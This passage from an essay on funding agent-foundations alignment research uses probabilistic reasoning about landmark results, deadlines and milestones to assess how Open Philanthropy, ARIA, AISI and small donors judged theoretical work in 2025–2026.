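Results that come after someone has built dangerously capable AI may be useless for preventing harm from it. A productive programme has a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one landmark result within three years and a 92 per cent chance within ten. A funder who expects dangerous AI in three years therefore has less reason to fund the programme than one who expects it in ten, even if both are certain that the programme is productive.

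A funder with less time needs a higher bar. Suppose the 10 per cent bar is right for a funder with ten years, and a programme's value is proportional to its chance of a result in time. With only three years, the bar rises to about 17 per cent (10 × 92 ÷ 53). The funder who started at even odds can then allow about eight years without a result rather than 11, and the one who started at 20 per cent can allow less than one.

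Engineers also need time to use a result. If that takes two years, a funder with a three-year deadline needs the result within one year, and the chance of that is only 22 per cent. With a ten-year deadline, the chance of getting the result in time is still 86 per cent. The research record is the same in all these cases, but the funder with the shorter deadline now needs a starting probability of at least 39 per cent to justify funding. Someone who starts at 20 per cent therefore shouldn't fund the programme at all.

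Few people can be certain of a deadline. A funder who thinks three years and ten years are equally likely should average the chances of a result under each, which gives 72 per cent if engineers can use the result at once. The bar then rises only to about 13 per cent, and a funder who started at even odds can wait a little under 10 years without results, rather than 11. Treating the shorter deadline as certain would be a mistake, because most of the programme's value depends on having more time.

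Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that preparadigmatic research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques. It gives three ways the research might still be in time: AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society might deliberately slow its development, or AI assistants might automate much of the research.

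The first two ways move the deadline, and the third changes the rate. If AI assistants tripled the rate of a productive programme, its chance of a landmark result within three years would rise from 53 to 89 per cent, close to its chance over ten years without them. But so far AI has been much better at proving theorems than at finding the right definitions, so it isn't clear that landmark results in agent foundations would speed up nearly that much.

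The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has already changed course because AI was advancing so fast. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to build AI systems with verifiable guarantees of safety, and it had planned to spend £18 million on an organisation that would develop the machine-learning part. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA explained that frontier AI had progressed faster than it expected. It would therefore stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools and would expand the tools instead. ARIA added that its confidence in the programme's vision was unchanged.

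MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 for much the same reason. In both cases, outsiders could easily conclude that the research was judged to be poor, when the concern was that it would take too long. A funder who stops for this reason should say so, because another funder who expects more time may want to take over.

### Two opposite mistakes

If logical induction counts as evidence that MIRI's research programme was productive, a long enough period without such a result would have counted against it. Researchers can always explain a lack of landmark results by saying that the problem is hard and that big results are years apart. If they would say this after three years, after ten and after thirty, they are treating the lack of results as equally likely whether the programme is productive or unproductive. That is only possible if both kinds of programme get landmark results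 at the same rate, in which case a landmark result would be no evidence that a programme is productive.

The opposite mistake is to cut every slow programme. The table below shows what would happen to programmes with the original rates if a funder cut each one that had no landmark result by a fixed date.

| Cut after | Productive programmes cut | Barren programmes cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 47% | 86% |
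| 5 years | 29% | 78% |
| 11 years | 6% | 58% |

A three-year limit would end nearly half of the productive programmes. If outsiders take three years to recognise a result, the limit would end all of them. A longer limit spares most of the productive programmes, but it costs more and gives unproductive ones more time to produce a result by chance.

Funders can also be too generous after a success. Starting from even odds, one landmark result extends the allowance from 11 years to about 19 in total, whenever in that time it comes. About eight more years is a lot to grant for one theorem, but a funder who still supports a group thirty years after its only success is relying on the group's reputation.

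Wrongly cutting a programme is harder to reverse than wrongly continuing it. A funder can stop paying for an unproductive programme next year, but once a productive one is cut, its researchers will take other jobs, and in a field this small there may be nobody else who knows the work. This is a reason to lean towards continuing support when the sums are small.

### What to ask for besides papers

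Since silence takes so long to become strong evidence, funders need something that tells them more each year.

Researchers can predict their own progress. For example, a group might say that within a year it expects either to prove a certain conjecture or to find a counterexample, and give a probability for each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that productive groups reach such a milestone 60 per cent of the time and unproductive ones 30 per cent. One missed milestone would then lower the odds that a group is productive almost as much as three years without results would. Soares's forecasts of his reviews in 2016 were useful for a similar reason, though they concerned other people's opinions rather than progress.

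The milestone has to be something that a group making no progress would probably miss. "Write two papers" doesn't qualify, because such a group could still do it. The milestone should also allow for negative results. In 2015, Sam Eisenstat disproved both versions of Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths, and MIRI learned that it should drop that approach. A funder who recorded only a missing paper would have wrongly counted that year as wasted.

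Expert review can show whether a group's partial results are any good before it has a landmark result. Reviewers need time to talk to the researchers and check that they have understood them. Dewey did this by writing a summary halfway through his review of MIRI. A reviewer could write a similar summary after a few days and let the researchers correct it before judging the work. This would remove a common excuse for a bad review, that the reviewer misunderstood the work, and would cost little compared with another year of funding.

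Staged grants let a funder learn a little about a project before committing more money. Open Philanthropy (2025) expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for "moonshots", entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. The money would let applicants write a fuller proposal, talk to advisers, look for co-founders and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency used a similar first stage for its £18 million award. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals, then cancelled that part of the programme. The teams lost the chance of the main award, but ARIA had committed only a small part of the money.

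Six-month stages are too short to test whether a programme produces landmark results. Even a productive programme has only a 12 per cent chance of a landmark result in that time, and six months without one would lower a 50 per cent estimate that a programme is productive only to about 48 per cent. Short stages are useful for checking whether a plan makes sense and whether the researchers can explain it. For theory, the longer stages need to last years, with a review before each renewal.

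Some evidence on active project management comes from the US Department of Energy's research agency, ARPA-E, whose staff can end a project early, shrink it or extend it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied the agency's internal data in *Know when to fold 'em* and found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or shrunk were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects of about the same final size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start.

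The finding suggests that staff could often recognise weak projects, though being cut partway through may also have disrupted some of them. It applies only partly to agent foundations. An energy project can fail a test that everybody accepts, such as whether a battery holds its charge, but no such test exists for a definition of agency. Taking risks early and cutting later is still sensible, but a funder of theory has to rely more on reviewers and wait longer before cutting.

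Finally, a funder can ask researchers to state in writing, before the grant begins, what would make them give up. Altair's plan comes close to giving such an answer. He hoped for a paper by the end of his third year and a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth, so a funder could ask him to agree to stop or change direction if neither had appeared. At the rates assumed above, six years without results would reduce even odds to a 23 per cent chance. That is above a 10 per cent threshold, but taking his two missed forecasts into account as well would make it a good deal lower.

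Researchers are more likely to admit that their work has failed if they won't immediately lose their income. MIRI could afford to admit in 2020 that its unpublished programme had largely failed, because it had already received its largest grant that year. An independent researcher with three months of savings is in a much harder position. A funder can make the admission easier by promising six months or a year of pay after a programme ends.

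### How funders judged theory in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call. It listed 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger. It was willing to fund theory. One starred area, on estimating how often a model will do something rare and harmful, was a favourite for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. For another, on why neural networks learn what they do, it required theorists to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims, and wanted them to run experiments early and often.

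Open Philanthropy said it "may also be interested" in research on the nature of agency, but only from people who had a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult questions and had engaged deeply with earlier work, or were willing to. It preferred proposals with some connection to experiments. It wrote that the topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It also said that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals, and that applicants with another option should take it.

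This is partly a judgment on the record, since it refers to history, but Open Philanthropy used the same sentence about designing more transparent AI models. It cited no specific results or failures in agent foundations. A funder who can't tell good proposals from bad ones has good reason to reject most of them, but other funders should infer very little from those rejections. Open Philanthropy also warned that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and it didn't claim to have ranked the most important ones.

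The track-record requirement makes sense when there is little feedback, because it uses evidence from before the grant. But it favours people like Garrabrant and Kosoy over newcomers. In 2015 both were still part-time associates of MIRI or had only just joined it, and it isn't obvious that either would have met the requirement.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more open approach. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and longer-term effects. AISI's *Our priority research areas* is ordered roughly from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical.

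AISI's *How to apply* (2025) required proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and to come from a team likely to deliver. "Actionable" is the hardest criterion for agent foundations to meet, because it requires tangible outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy or safer AI systems. However, AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* calls for a team's five most relevant pieces of earlier work rather than a full list, so a theorist with one excellent paper and four decent ones is at no disadvantage against someone with fifty.

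AISI's review process also gave each shortlisted applicant about four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. A separate panel then assessed the proposal, and AISI kept sponsors off that panel so that they wouldn't argue for their own applicants. This protects against favouritism, but the person who has talked with the researchers the most has no vote. Dewey's 2016 review of MIRI had the opposite weakness, because he both tried to understand the researchers and judged them.

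*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Theorists can therefore win these grants, though the announcement doesn't say how many of the 60 projects study idealised agents.

The grant conditions suit projects with a definite end better than open-ended theory. AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, or four to six months for those it funded directly. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones, and at the end it checks whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. If grantees can't complete a project, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless there are valid reasons.

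A productive programme has only a 39 per cent chance of a landmark result in two years, so AISI is right not to judge these grants by landmark results. Its milestones could work well for a well-defined part of a theory, such as a regret bound for one class of problems. They fit less well when researchers don't yet know what the right question is. Someone who finds in the third month that a definition is wrong has learned something important but can no longer deliver what they promised. The reviewers would decide whether that is a valid reason for missing the milestone.

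Small donors can support work that doesn't fit these procedures. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, apparently from 2024, explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The donor was a regrantor on the funding platform Manifund, with a budget to give away at his own discretion. He thought that PIBBSS mainly supported "blue sky" research, some of which was unlikely to be useful but might be critical if alignment turned out to be unusually hard, or if there was more time than he expected. He also thought that large funders had moved away from such work, including agent foundations.

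He admitted he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts, whom he expected PIBBSS to provide. His evidence was mostly about people. He praised its record of recruiting experienced academics, named three lines of research he liked, and vouched for staff he knew. He was deferring to PIBBSS's choice of applicants but hadn't examined how it chose them. He gave the smallest amount that would let the project go ahead, partly so that other donors would have time to consider contributing. This is a reasonable way to fund work one can't judge, as long as later donors don't mistake his gift for an expert endorsement.

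Nora Ammann, PIBBSS's co-founder, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the organization's research output after two years. She remained optimistic about theory, but thought that theorists working without experiments have trouble telling what to do next or whether they are making progress. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody had turned them into testable claims. She didn't want to reject every theory that lacked a test, but she wanted its developers to look for one.

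Adam Scholl objected that it is hard to imagine Darwin, Shannon or Sadi Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics, relying much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. PIBBSS's research director, Lucas Teixeira, agreed that important new theories have often used evidence in unfamiliar ways, but he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the engineering of their time. Carnot was writing about existing steam engines. His example supports asking theorists to stay familiar with real systems, but it doesn't justify expecting a successful experiment from them every six months.

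Open Philanthropy and the regrantor both admitted that they had trouble judging this research. Open Philanthropy responded by raising its bar, while the regrantor relied on somebody else's judgment. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since moved some way towards delegating, with a grant to Resolution that lets the organisation decide how much to spend on agent foundations. Delegating makes sense if the delegate has both the expertise to judge the research and the freedom to refuse funding. People who already work in the field usually have the expertise, but they may find it hard to close a colleague's programme.

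The most open of these programmes may also be the least dependable. The British government announced the first grants in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement mentioned a second round, which AISI expected to open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute planned other academic grants. If some of the 60 projects stop publishing in 2027, later funders should check whether those projects still had funding before counting the lack of results as evidence.
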